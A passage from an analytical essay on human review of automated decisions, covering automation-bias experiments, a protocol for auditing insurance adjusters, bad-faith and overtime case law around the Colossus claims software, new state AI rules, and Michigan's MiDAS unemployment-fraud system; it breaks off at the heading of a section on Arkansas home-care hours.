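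Participants found the slower designs more complex, although they did not like them significantly less on average. Those who most liked and trusted their system tended to do worse when it was wrong. A manager who lets adjusters vote for their favourite screen could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

The main drawback for an insurer of having adjusters value each claim before they see the software's range is the time it takes. The method fails if adjusters can run the software privately before writing down a value, or if they have used it for so long that their own values match its ranges.

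### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Warning adjusters that the software makes mistakes costs almost nothing. *Check the box!*, the study of software that preselects job applicants, tested such a warning on 93 people, mostly psychology students. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants. The software's ratings for each job contained three planted mistakes. Two applicants had high ratings despite lacking an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the software hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could discover the mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

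One group read only a basic description of the software. A second group also read that similar systems made errors, along with an instruction to check all relevant information. A third group read the basic description and a notice that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
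|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning led people to open nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job, but it did not significantly improve their choices for either job. They still rated their own decisions more highly than the group with the basic description did. The notice of responsibility did not significantly affect how much people checked or how often they chose correctly.

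Checking may still help despite these null results. Participants who opened more detailed pages generally chose better, though that may be because conscientious people do both. The group with the basic description already chose correctly more than four times out of five, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers point to earlier work that might explain why the notice failed. In that work, people did better when they were accountable for how they decided, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. An insurer could therefore ask an adjuster which records she read instead of reminding her that she is responsible for the payment.

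In Skitka's experiment, explaining the two types of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Such a warning is worth giving, but an insurer shouldn't count it as a safeguard. Training that exposes adjusters to real system mistakes may work better, since *Check the box!* cites research in which people checked more after encountering a system's errors.

### Rules, missing facts and uncertainty

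Participants in Janssen and colleagues' study made correct decisions most often when they could see the rules, and a claims screen could show its rules too. For the driver with whiplash, it would display the rule that gives 40 points regardless of how long the symptoms are likely to last. It would also list facts that the calculation left out, such as the neurologist's prediction and the ringing in the driver's ears. An adjuster could then look for omissions without remembering which questions the software leaves out.

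The screen could also show how much settlements for similar claims have varied. If past claims with the same codes settled for anything from $6,000 to $15,000, a recommended range of $8,000 to $10,000 looks much less precise.

More information can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI assistance for people labelling items. When the AI was wrong, seeing its judgement, evidence and reasoning together roughly halved people's odds of labelling correctly, compared with no assistance. Adding the AI's confidence made little difference. People who saw only the judgement, or only supporting material, did not do significantly worse than unassisted people.

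This suggests showing the adjuster the relevant records and rules before the range and leaving out any argument for the answer. Confidence figures seem less promising. In *To Trust or to Think*, telling people when the AI was unsure of a suggestion worked no better than an explanation alone.

An insurer doesn't need anyone's permission to list the facts that its software ignores, but it would need the vendor's cooperation to display the rules. The list has to be short, because adjusters will stop reading a screen that shows 40 missing facts on every claim.

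### Reasons for agreeing

*Who Goes First?* suggests asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI system about a critical finding. This would improve the record of disagreements but also make agreeing easier than disagreeing. In the previous section's example, paperwork raised the certainty an adjuster needed for an override from 77 to 92 percent. Requiring the same paperwork when she agrees would lower that threshold back to 77 percent.

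The question put to a reviewer has to be specific. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes asking, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An adjuster who accepts the whiplash range would have to answer that it assumes the driver will recover within months, which the neurologist's letter contradicts. She could also give the page number that supports her prognosis code, which an auditor can check in seconds.

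The evidence for this change is limited. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. It adds that people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. Telling people that they would have to explain their choice afterwards made no difference in *Check the box!*, so the adjuster should probably answer before she approves the range.

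Even at two minutes a file, writing reasons would take about 33 hours for 1,000 files. The most likely failure is that adjusters will paste "consistent with medical records" into every file. An auditor can search for repeated wording. If most answers are identical, the insurer should change the question or drop it.

### Routine tests and corrections to the rules

Seeded errors measure how many mistakes adjusters catch, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a move to different work or retraining. They also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. Adjusters could do this through blind valuations of closed claims.

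But they warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. An adjuster whose bonus depends on catching seeded errors may search every file for a mismatched prognosis code and skim the rest. An insurer can reduce this risk by varying the errors and reporting results for the whole office.

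When an adjuster catches an error, she corrects one claim. If a rule caused the error, the next claimant with the same injury will get the same wrong range until somebody changes the rule. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes what it is like to review a system without seeing your corrections have any effect. For three months, eight university tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week, but the assistant received their feedback only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their corrections mattered. A better screen made the work more stimulating and sociable but did not remove that doubt. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught.

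A claims office could group overrides by rule, send them to a named person who can change the rules, and have that person reply to each adjuster. If 12 of a month's 15 overrides of the whiplash rule involve nerve symptoms, the software probably needs a separate code for them. Well-documented overrides should also stay in the closed-file study used to tune the software, even if they fall far outside the recommended range.

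Feedback can make a system's rules worse if it treats every agreement by an adjuster as evidence that the rules are right. Mitchell and colleagues describe this danger for AI systems that learn from the approvals of tired reviewers. Tuning an expert system's rules has the same weakness, because a settlement that an adjuster accepted without reading the file counts as much as one she checked carefully. Independent valuations are better evidence for changing a rule.

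### Automating simple cases openly

A manager might reasonably doubt that these changes are worth the trouble. In the earlier example, a fairly attentive reviewer got only one more claim in 1,000 right than a colleague who accepted every recommendation. Nominal review costs money and misleads customers into thinking someone has considered their case. An insurer could instead let software decide the simple cases, tell claimants that it does, and have people handle exceptions and appeals. Claimants would then know when no one had read their file and have good reason to ask for a person to review it.

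Reviewers might also prefer to focus on borderline cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades. These are participants' impressions and don't show which approach caught more mistakes.

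Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains how nominal review could be worse than none. Green surveyed 41 policies, of which 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the protection these policies promise. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Allegheny County, for example, defended its child-welfare tool partly by saying that staff were willing to use their own discretion. The person who makes the final decision can also take the blame when something goes wrong.

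Allegheny is also one of the better counterexamples, since its hotline workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. Green acknowledges this research but finds the evidence against human oversight stronger overall. Mitchell and colleagues reply that organisations should give reviewers the time, skills and incentives they need. This is persuasive only if the organisation then measures whether its reviewers catch more errors, because otherwise it offers the same false reassurance that Green criticises.

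Green does not recommend full automation either. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Green also criticises reliance on appeals, because they put the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Correction can be slow, and the person who hears the appeal may be no better at judging the algorithm's output.

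Injury claims raise two further problems. The software can't pick out every exception. The driver's claim, for example, looks like ordinary whiplash until someone reads the neurologist's letter. And because a settlement is usually final, the claimant needs to be able to request a review before signing. Open automation therefore makes most sense for claims with few facts, all easy to verify, and people should still check a random sample.

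### A protocol for 1,000 files a month

Suppose a claims office handles 1,000 injury files a month and sorts them into two groups. The first group contains 600 files in which treatment ended within 90 days, the doctor recorded a full recovery and there is no specialist's report. The office offers these claimants the top of the software's range. Its letter says that software set the figure and that an adjuster will review it free of charge if the claimant asks before settling.

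The other 400 files get a full review. The adjuster reads the records, enters her own value, cites the pages that support it, and only then sees the system's range and the list of facts the range leaves out. She answers the same short questions whether she accepts the range or overrides it. If her first value is more than 20 percent outside the range, a second adjuster values the claim without seeing either figure and then settles the disagreement.

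| Task | Files a month | Time per file | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a value and reasons | 400 | 15 minutes | 100 |
| Second valuation after a disagreement | 60 | 30 minutes | 30 |
| Checking simple claims against the records | 60 | 20 minutes | 20 |
| Reviews requested by claimants | 30 | 40 minutes | 20 |
| Preparing and handling seeded errors | 30 | 60 minutes | 30 |
| Blind valuation of closed claims by three adjusters | 20 | 90 minutes in total | 30 |
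| Meeting of five people about overrides and rules | | | 10 |
| Total | | | 240 |

These invented figures add up to one and a half full-time jobs at 160 hours a month. If adjusters used to spend 15 minutes on a routine check of each simple claim, dropping that check would save 150 hours. The net increase would be 90 hours, or a little over five minutes per claim.

The office chooses the 60 simple claims at random, and someone other than the original adjuster checks them. If she finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, or 30 of the 600 claims. Three months without a mistake would lower that limit to under 2 percent.

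Half of the 30 seeded errors are wrong codes, and half are files with an important fact missing from the software's input. The office mixes these test files in with the 400 and stops any offers on them from going out. If adjusters catch 18 of the 30 in a month, their true detection rate could be from about 42 to 75 percent. Catching 54 of 90 over three months narrows the range to between 50 and 70 percent. For the blind valuations, the office picks ten accepted and ten overridden claims at random.

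The manager should decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, if adjusters catch fewer than half of the seeded errors in a quarter, the office could reduce caseloads and stop telling claimants that an adjuster has checked the software's figure until the results improve. The office should also compare the software's ranges with jury verdicts and outside valuations once a year, because the monthly tests could fail to show that the software is tuned to produce low figures.

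## Who answers when an insurer follows its software

An insurer that tests its adjusters with seeded errors creates records that a claimant's lawyer can ask for. If adjusters caught only 12 of 30 errors one month and the company changed nothing, the results could help show that it knew its review was weak. Whether the claimant can use them depends on whether the insurer is the claimant's own or another party's, and on which state's law applies.

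### The duty of good faith

*Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith* (2025), a guide by the Arizona law firm JSH, lists three duties that a liability insurer owes its own customer: to defend the customer against lawsuits, to pay the claims that the policy covers, and to act in good faith and deal fairly. An insurer can breach the third duty by the way it handles a claim, even if it eventually pays.

The driver with whiplash is claiming against the other driver's insurer, so he is not its customer, and in most states he can't sue it for bad faith over its $8,500 offer. He can refuse the offer and sue the driver who hit him. If the insurer turns down a reasonable settlement and a jury then awards more than the policy covers, that driver is personally liable for the excess and may have a bad-faith claim against the insurer. A $14,000 injury is unlikely to lead to an award that large.

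If the other driver had no insurance, the injured driver can claim on the uninsured-motorist cover in his own policy. The adjuster might use the same program and see the same range, but her employer now owes him a duty of good faith. His remedy for a breach still depends on the state. Butler's *Pushing the Envelope* lists several states, including Florida, Georgia and Illinois, whose courts have rejected policyholders' bad-faith claims under judge-made law, although a statute may provide a remedy instead.

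Arizona allows bad-faith claims against insurers. The policyholder must show both that the insurer had no reasonable basis for denying the claim and that it knew this or recklessly disregarded it. An honest mistake is not enough, according to JSH's *Insurance Bad Faith Discovery* (2025). But Arizona's Supreme Court held in *Zilisch* (2000) that naming an amount "within the range of possibility" is not an absolute defence, because the insurer must also investigate adequately and evaluate the claim reasonably.

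Under this test, an adjuster who overlooks the neurologist's letter by accident has probably not acted in bad faith. One who reads it, values the claim at $14,000 and offers $8,500 to meet a target is much closer to bad faith. An insurer that knows its adjusters don't open medical records could also be liable, since a failure to investigate can count as reckless disregard.

ALFA International's *Insurance Law* explains that Arizona law bars the use of the state's claims-handling rules as the standard in a private suit, so a policyholder can't win just by proving that the insurer broke them.

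### Cases in which the adjuster left the range

*Milhone v. Allstate Ins. Co.*, a 2003 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, concerned Brian Milhone, a Phoenix police officer who had back pain and bruises after a car accident. Allstate's claims software, Colossus, gave a range of $5,800 to $6,300. Allstate offered $5,819, then raised its offer to $6,320 after Milhone asked for $10,000. Milhone said he would accept $7,000 or go to arbitration. Allstate refused to pay $7,000, and the arbitrators awarded him $9,000.

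Milhone sued for bad faith. He argued that Colossus was mandatory, did not account for how an injury affected a particular person, and came with training that threatened adjusters with poor reviews if they paid too much. The judge ruled for Allstate without a trial. He noted that the final offer was above the range, so the adjuster had not been bound by it, and reasoned that adjusters could overcome any "bad faith" in the program by changing the amount themselves.

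The final offer exceeded the range by only $20. An auditor who allowed a 5 percent margin would not count that as an override, and the arbitrators decided the payment. The offer is weak evidence that the adjuster had valued the claim independently, although she and her colleagues first arrived at a figure below the range, which suggests that they had done some thinking of their own.

Leaving the range was only part of the reason Allstate won. Its last offer covered all $3,166 of Milhone's medical bills and about as much again for pain and suffering. The judge thought no reasonable jury could call the offer unreasonable merely because the arbitrators awarded $2,680 more. He also said Milhone had not explained why using a uniform system was bad faith. *The Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages*, a law review article, goes further and argues that using the program demonstrates good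 faith.

The adjuster departed much further from the software's recommendation in *Kosierowski v. Allstate Ins. Co* (1999), a federal case in Pennsylvania about a policyholder whose injuries exceeded the other driver's insurance. Plitt (2013), in *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must*, reports that Colossus first gave a range of $11,624 to $13,824. The adjuster thought the claim was worth $50,000 to $60,000 and offered $50,000 the same day. Allstate eventually paid $80,000. The court held that the alleged faults in Colossus were irrelevant to the bad-faith claim because the adjuster had consistently used his own judgement.

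Two days after the $50,000 offer, a second run of the program with different variables produced a range of $50,760 to $61,060. The new variables may have been legitimate, but Allstate's best evidence was the record of the first run, because the adjuster had offered more than three and a half times the top of that range. If Allstate had kept only the second run, its records would have shown an offer slightly below the recommended range.

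### What follows for an adjuster who never leaves it

An adjuster does not act in bad faith merely by settling a claim within Colossus's range. Suppose an adjuster settled all of her last 400 claims within the software's ranges. Under the reasoning in *Milhone*, this record would not be enough to prove bad faith, because the policyholder must connect a general practice to the handling of his own claim. But the insurer could not argue that she departed from the software when she disagreed with it, so it would need other evidence that she had evaluated the claim.

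*Young v. Allstate Ins. Co* (2003), which the same judge decided two months before *Milhone*, shows what evidence can take a case to a jury. Sabrina Young's arbitrators also awarded $9,000, after Allstate had offered $4,683.48 and later $5,300. The judge let her claim continue because she had evidence that the first offer left out several medical bills and some lost earnings. Documents in the file also seemed to show that the offer included nothing for pain and suffering, although the adjusters testified that it did. The judge dismissed her broader claim that Allstate's claims manual was a scheme to underpay people, because she had not shown that it affected her.

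The opinion doesn't mention Colossus, but an auditor can learn from comparing the two cases. Both policyholders had the same insurer, judge and award, but the one who mostly criticised the system lost, while the one who could point to specific omissions in her own file was able to continue her case. For the driver with whiplash, brief evidence that nobody considered the neurologist's letter would probably help more than much more detailed evidence about the software's tuning.

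Judges may also leave the question of reliance on software to a jury. Claims Journal (2020) describes a Colorado case about a Mitchell program that Allstate used to review medical bills. The two sides disputed whether Allstate had based its denial on the software or on a fair review of the entire file. Judge Tafoya declined to settle this without a trial and said the jury must decide whether Allstate's method, including its use of the program, was reasonable.

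Plitt, an insurance coverage lawyer, argues that adjusters should not have to depart from the software's recommended range to show good faith, since most claims will fall within it and an adjuster may honestly agree with the software. He advises adjusters to record which medical findings mattered, what information was missing and why they chose a particular figure within the range. These notes could be evidence of judgement, because an auditor can compare them with the medical records. Plitt also suggests writing in the file that Colossus is only a tool, but an insurer could add that sentence to every claim automatically, so it would not show whether the adjuster thought for herself.

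### The Farmers overtime case

Adjusters at Farmers Insurance Exchange sued for overtime pay, which brought the working practices of thousands of adjusters under scrutiny. American employers must normally pay extra for work beyond 40 hours a week, but administrative employees whose work includes "discretion and independent judgment" are exempt. Farmers argued that its adjusters were exempt, so showing that they made real decisions helped its case, as it helps an insurer accused of bad faith.

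*In Re Farmers Ins. Exchange Claims Representatives Overtime Pay Litigation* (2003), decided by the federal district court in Oregon after a three-week trial, describes how Farmers used Colossus. Adjusters had to use it wherever it applied, generally on claims above $1,000. The exceptions included deaths, brain and spinal injuries, suspected fraud and claims that would obviously reach the policy limit. An adjuster needed a supervisor's approval to settle above Colossus's range but not below it. If her assessment fell outside the range in either direction, she had to document the outside factors that supported it, such as a witness's credibility.

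No insurer appears to have published an override rate for Colossus, but this trial produced one. Adjusters used the program in about 70 percent of injury claims. About 30 percent of those claims settled above the program's range and 13 percent settled below it. The override rate was therefore about 43 percent by the usual definition, which counts any settlement outside the range.

Farmers' adjusters therefore did not "rarely" override the software. The figure also contradicts a description of the company from the same year. In PropertyCasualty360's *Claims Software Cited in Bad Faith Suit* (2003), a Mr. Nelson, discussing a claimant's suit against Farmers, quotes a former claims supervisor as saying "To Farmers, COLOSSUS is God". Some offices may have treated the program that way, but across the company, more than two in five settlements fell outside its range.

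The court's percentages are approximate and describe one insurer more than 20 years ago. The court did not give the counts, the period or any margin for small differences. The percentages are also based on settlements, which depend partly on the claimant, and would leave out any disagreement that an adjuster resolved by changing a code.

A high override rate can also indicate poor software. The judge, Robert Jones, wrote in 2003 that Colossus was "a waste of time and money" and had cost Farmers more than $10 million a year. He said courtroom demonstrations had produced "patently erroneous" results that undervalued the company's exposure. His amended findings, *In Re Farmers Insurance Exchange Claims Representatives' Overtime Pay Litigation* (2004), repeat the percentages but omit these remarks from the same paragraph. He still concluded that the program "does not and cannot replace" an adjuster's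 judgement and experience.

The approval rule evidently did not stop adjusters from exceeding the range. Witnesses said that supervisors agreed 75 to 100 percent of the time when adjusters asked to settle above their personal spending limits. Asking to exceed the range was a different request, but the approval rate suggests that it had some chance of success. To check for overpayment, Farmers audited a sample of closed files and aimed to keep overpayment on injury claims to 2 percent, but the findings contain no mention of a matching target for underpayment.

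Jones held "without hesitation" that injury adjusters used enough discretion to be exempt. He held that adjusters who assessed damaged cars were not exempt, partly because software limited their choices, and that some who handled property claims were not exempt either. His court awarded nearly $52.5 million to 1,039 adjusters. The Ninth Circuit reversed this in *Miller v. Farmers Insurance* (2006), holding that all the adjusters were exempt under federal law. It said that using software to estimate claims does not remove the need for judgement, any more than consulting a reference book or an appraiser does. It sent the claims under Colorado, Minnesota and Oregon law back to the lower court because those states appeared to have stricter tests.

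An insurer could easily read too much into this ruling. The passage on software concerns car damage, since Jones had already found the Colossus users exempt. The overtime test also depends on what a job includes, not on what happened on a particular file. An adjuster who accepts every range Colossus gives for the value of an injury may still decide whether the policy covers the loss, who was at fault and how to negotiate, so she could still be exempt from overtime.

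### Hensley and Allstate's agreement with the states

In *Hensley*, the class action that brought many of the Colossus documents to light, the claimants challenged the system itself. Georgia Hensley was a customer of Encompass, an Allstate company that had used Colossus to assess her injury. The suit named many insurers and three software vendors: CSC, ISO and Mitchell. The case settled in 2009, and Romano and Hunter put the payments to class members at more than $400 million. They don't say how much of that the vendors paid, and the settlement was not a finding that the ranges were too low.

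State regulators were examining Allstate at about the same time. Claims Journal reports that the company agreed in 2010 to pay $10 million to 45 states after an 18-month examination led by Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York. Romano and Hunter put the number at 47 states. The money was for training state examiners in claims software, so none of it compensated claimants.

Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, to use a uniform method to choose the claims for tuning it, and to strengthen its internal audits. It also promised not to require adjusters to settle "solely" on the value that Colossus recommended, and not to reward them for settling at or near it. The promise about requirements is weak, because an insurer could keep it and still make adjusters start from the recommended range and get approval to leave it. The promise about rewards goes further because it removes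 a reason to defer to the software.

New York's insurance superintendent, James Wrynn, said the examination had found "no systemic underpayment" of injury claims. Romano and Hunter reply that the examiners checked the wrong things. The agreement mentions no review of data entry, so it does not show whether adjusters chose codes that matched the medical records. An examiner could confirm that the tuning was uniform and still miss an office that routinely entered "resolved" for people still in pain. The examiners also never interviewed Romano, despite his role at Allstate.

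This criticism is persuasive about what the examination could have detected, but it doesn't prove that wrong codes were common, and Romano and Hunter don't count them. Regulators could find out how common they were by drawing a random sample of closed claims and having an independent person re-enter each one from the medical records. They would also need a copy of the original consultation, which Romano and Hunter wanted Allstate to give every claimant.

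In a letter to two state commissioners, the Consumer Federation of America (2014) added two objections about tuning. Each change built on earlier ones, so a better process would not undo past reductions unless the insurer started over with a new benchmark session. The software also had no adjustment for inflation, so it would still price injuries at old values in a region that had not been re-tuned for years. If an insurer last set a point at $200 ten years ago and prices have since risen 30 percent, it would need to pay $260 a point to keep up.

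The letter complained that the regulators had taken no further steps and that individuals were left with only lawsuits, which are slow and expensive. It also urged the regulators to consider a model law barring insurers from using such programs, arguing that each person experiences pain differently. This goes much further than demanding a fair check on the software, and the letter doesn't explain how unaided adjusters would avoid paying very different sums for the same injury.

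### Newer rules on AI and human review

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. More than 20 states had issued it in some form by the end of 2025. In the bulletin, regulators remind insurers that existing law, including the rules on unfair claims practices, applies to decisions that AI supports. They also ask insurers to keep a written programme for controlling these systems and to check the ones they buy from vendors.

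The bulletin treats human involvement as one factor in deciding how strict an insurer's controls should be, but does not require a person to approve each decision. An insurer might therefore apply lighter controls to claims software because an adjuster makes the final offer. That would be a mistake if the adjuster accepts every range the software suggests. A regulator should ask for evidence of what adjusters do before accepting their involvement as a reason for lighter controls.

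Several states have gone further in health insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, bars software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and effective mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and to use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

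| Measure | What the reviewer must do | Does it reach fixed-rule software? | Does it cover injury settlements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin, 2023 | Nothing on each decision; the insurer documents its controls | Probably, since it defines AI broadly | Yes |
| California SB 1120, 2024 | A clinician considers the patient's own records and circumstances | Yes, it covers algorithms and "other software tools" | No |
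| Arizona HB 2175, 2025 | A medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement | Yes, whatever the source of the recommendation | No |

Both statutes require judgement as well as a signature, but judgement is harder to prove. Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials in batches even though many states already required a doctor's review. The new wording gives a regulator a better argument against batches signed in ten seconds, but someone still has to obtain the time stamps and check whether the doctor opened the file. States have been passing laws on this subject often, so an insurer should check the current text of each one.

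Neither statute would help the driver with whiplash, because both protect patients who need their health insurer to pay for care, and he is negotiating a payment for pain. A law about denials could also fail to cover him, since the insurer has offered to settle his claim, but for $8,500 when the injury is worth $14,000.

Federal law limits these statutes too. States have little power over Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the nH Predict lawsuit, or over health plans that employers fund themselves. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and to call for legislation to override them.

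An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't normally displace state insurance regulation either, unless that law specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still override the states by saying so clearly. A law that pre-empted only rules about AI might leave Arizona's requirement standing, since it applies to a recommendation from any source. It would also be unclear whether a fixed-rule program such as Colossus counts as AI under such a law.

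### Adjuster, insurer and vendor

The adjuster is the most visible person behind a low offer, but she is usually not liable for it. Cozen O'Connor's *What Is That Smell* summarises a 2008 decision in which a federal court in Arizona held that an outside adjuster was not liable for breach of contract or bad faith, but that the insurer that hired it was responsible for its actions. The rule varies between states. An employee may still have to testify about how she reached her figure, and her employer may discipline her for overpaying or breaking its rules.

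The insurer has the contract with the policyholder and owes the duty of good faith, so it can't pass that duty to a program. It also can't easily blame the vendor, CSC, for the tuning if it signed CSC's agreement accepting responsibility for that tuning. If an adjuster at such a company follows a range that management set 20 percent too low, the manager who approved the tuning is the person to question, and the company is the natural defendant.

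A vendor is harder to hold responsible. It has no contract with the claimant, and it can say that the insurer chose the dollar values and the adjuster chose the codes. But according to Romano and Hunter, CSC also proposed options for re-tuning and influenced the severity values. If the value for whiplash with nerve symptoms were too low, every insurer using it would get the same low score, however carefully its adjusters entered the facts. *Hensley* might have tested whether a vendor owes claimants anything for such an error, but the case settled without a ruling on that question.

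Romano and Hunter want states to regulate these vendors as "advisory organizations", a category that already included ISO. Regulators could then examine a vendor directly and order it to correct errors. The NAIC bulletin relies more on the insurer, which is expected to vet its vendors and seek contract terms that allow audits and cooperation with regulators. That may work for a large company with bargaining power. A small insurer that licenses Colossus did not set the severity values alone and might struggle to get them explained, so it may not know the reason for a bad value when a regulator asks.

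## Who answers in public offices and courts

A public office has duties to the people it decides about, even though it has no contract with them. In the United States, it may not take someone's property without due process of law, which normally means telling the person what the accusation is and giving them a fair chance to reply. Michigan's unemployment agency faced years of lawsuits for failing to do this. Its own review of the cases also produced rare figures on computer findings that staff had handled.

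### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to find discrepancies between what unemployed people and their employers had reported. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, decided in December 2020, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into code.

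When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the rules treated her silence as deliberate fraud. They treated certain answers the same way, even if she said she hadn't given false information on purpose. The program could not determine whether anyone had intended to deceive the agency.

Another rule created discrepancies where none existed. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported theirs by the week. According to the complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over all its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other seven. Her average would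 be $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $3,500. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

The penalty could reach four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had to repay $7,095 and owed a $28,380 penalty. The state collected such debts by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

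The best-known error rate, 93 percent, comes from a first review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Gilman applies it to all the accusations in a law journal article, but the final figure was lower. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published that August, gives the results for every case in which the claimant had not appealed.

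| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended fraud. The original fraud findings and the penalties were still wrong.

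### What the investigators added

The figures can't establish whether investigators halved the error rate, because they cover only accusations that ended in a fraud finding and leave out the people investigators cleared.

If the computer referred 1,000 cases with the same mix as those it decided alone, 850 would have been wrong and 150 right. Investigators who kept all 150 right accusations would have had to clear about 732 of the 850 wrong ones to leave an error rate of 44 percent. But perhaps the agency referred cases with stronger evidence, of which only 44 percent were wrong. Investigators could then have confirmed every case without looking and produced the same figure. An auditor would need to know how many people the investigators cleared to tell which happened, and the agency's announcement doesn't include that number.

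*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. The staff had used the same bad method as the computer. In another 15 percent, the agency obtained new information once it reached the claimant, so an investigator who had reached her the first time might have avoided the error. Some of the wage cases may have involved real fraud, because the agency reversed them unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

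Lawson's opinion explains why an attentive investigator might have made little difference. Staff could decide cases themselves, but they applied the same logic trees as the system and had to find fraud if the questionnaire went unanswered. CSG, a consulting company advising the agency, had recommended letting examiners review the system's proposed decisions. But it also wanted a manager to approve any decision that went against the system, though not those that agreed with it, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Lawson doesn't say whether the agency adopted the approval rule.

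The case files also show how little "involvement" could mean. An employee opened all three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk. MiDAS then moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and marked the steps "batch", its label for an automatic change. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions. In Michelle Davison's file, by contrast, employees' names appear beside every step but one, yet she won her appeal against the finding in 2017.

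### Who paid for MiDAS

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and senior official at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to Lawson's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud. The agency's director replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

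The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a federal settlement in which the state agreed to send findings by post as well as email and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

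Refunds didn't compensate people for evictions or bankruptcies. It was unclear whether they could sue the state for damages until *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), in which four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that they could. The four reasoned that a constitutional right needs a remedy, and that neither the constitution nor the legislature had supplied another adequate one. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts could sometimes award damages, and found that this case didn't meet it. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people joined, according to Bridge Michigan, so the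 average is about $6,250 each before legal fees.

The contractors argued that they had only built what the state asked for. Lawson refused to dismiss the case on that ground, since FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and CSG had managed the project. He also held that the plaintiffs could sue even if employees had taken part "every step of the way", because they complained of poor notice as well as automation. The claims against both companies were still pending in June 2023, when the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that two agency supervisors had qualified immunity. That immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had violated due process.

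### Home-care hours in Arkansas

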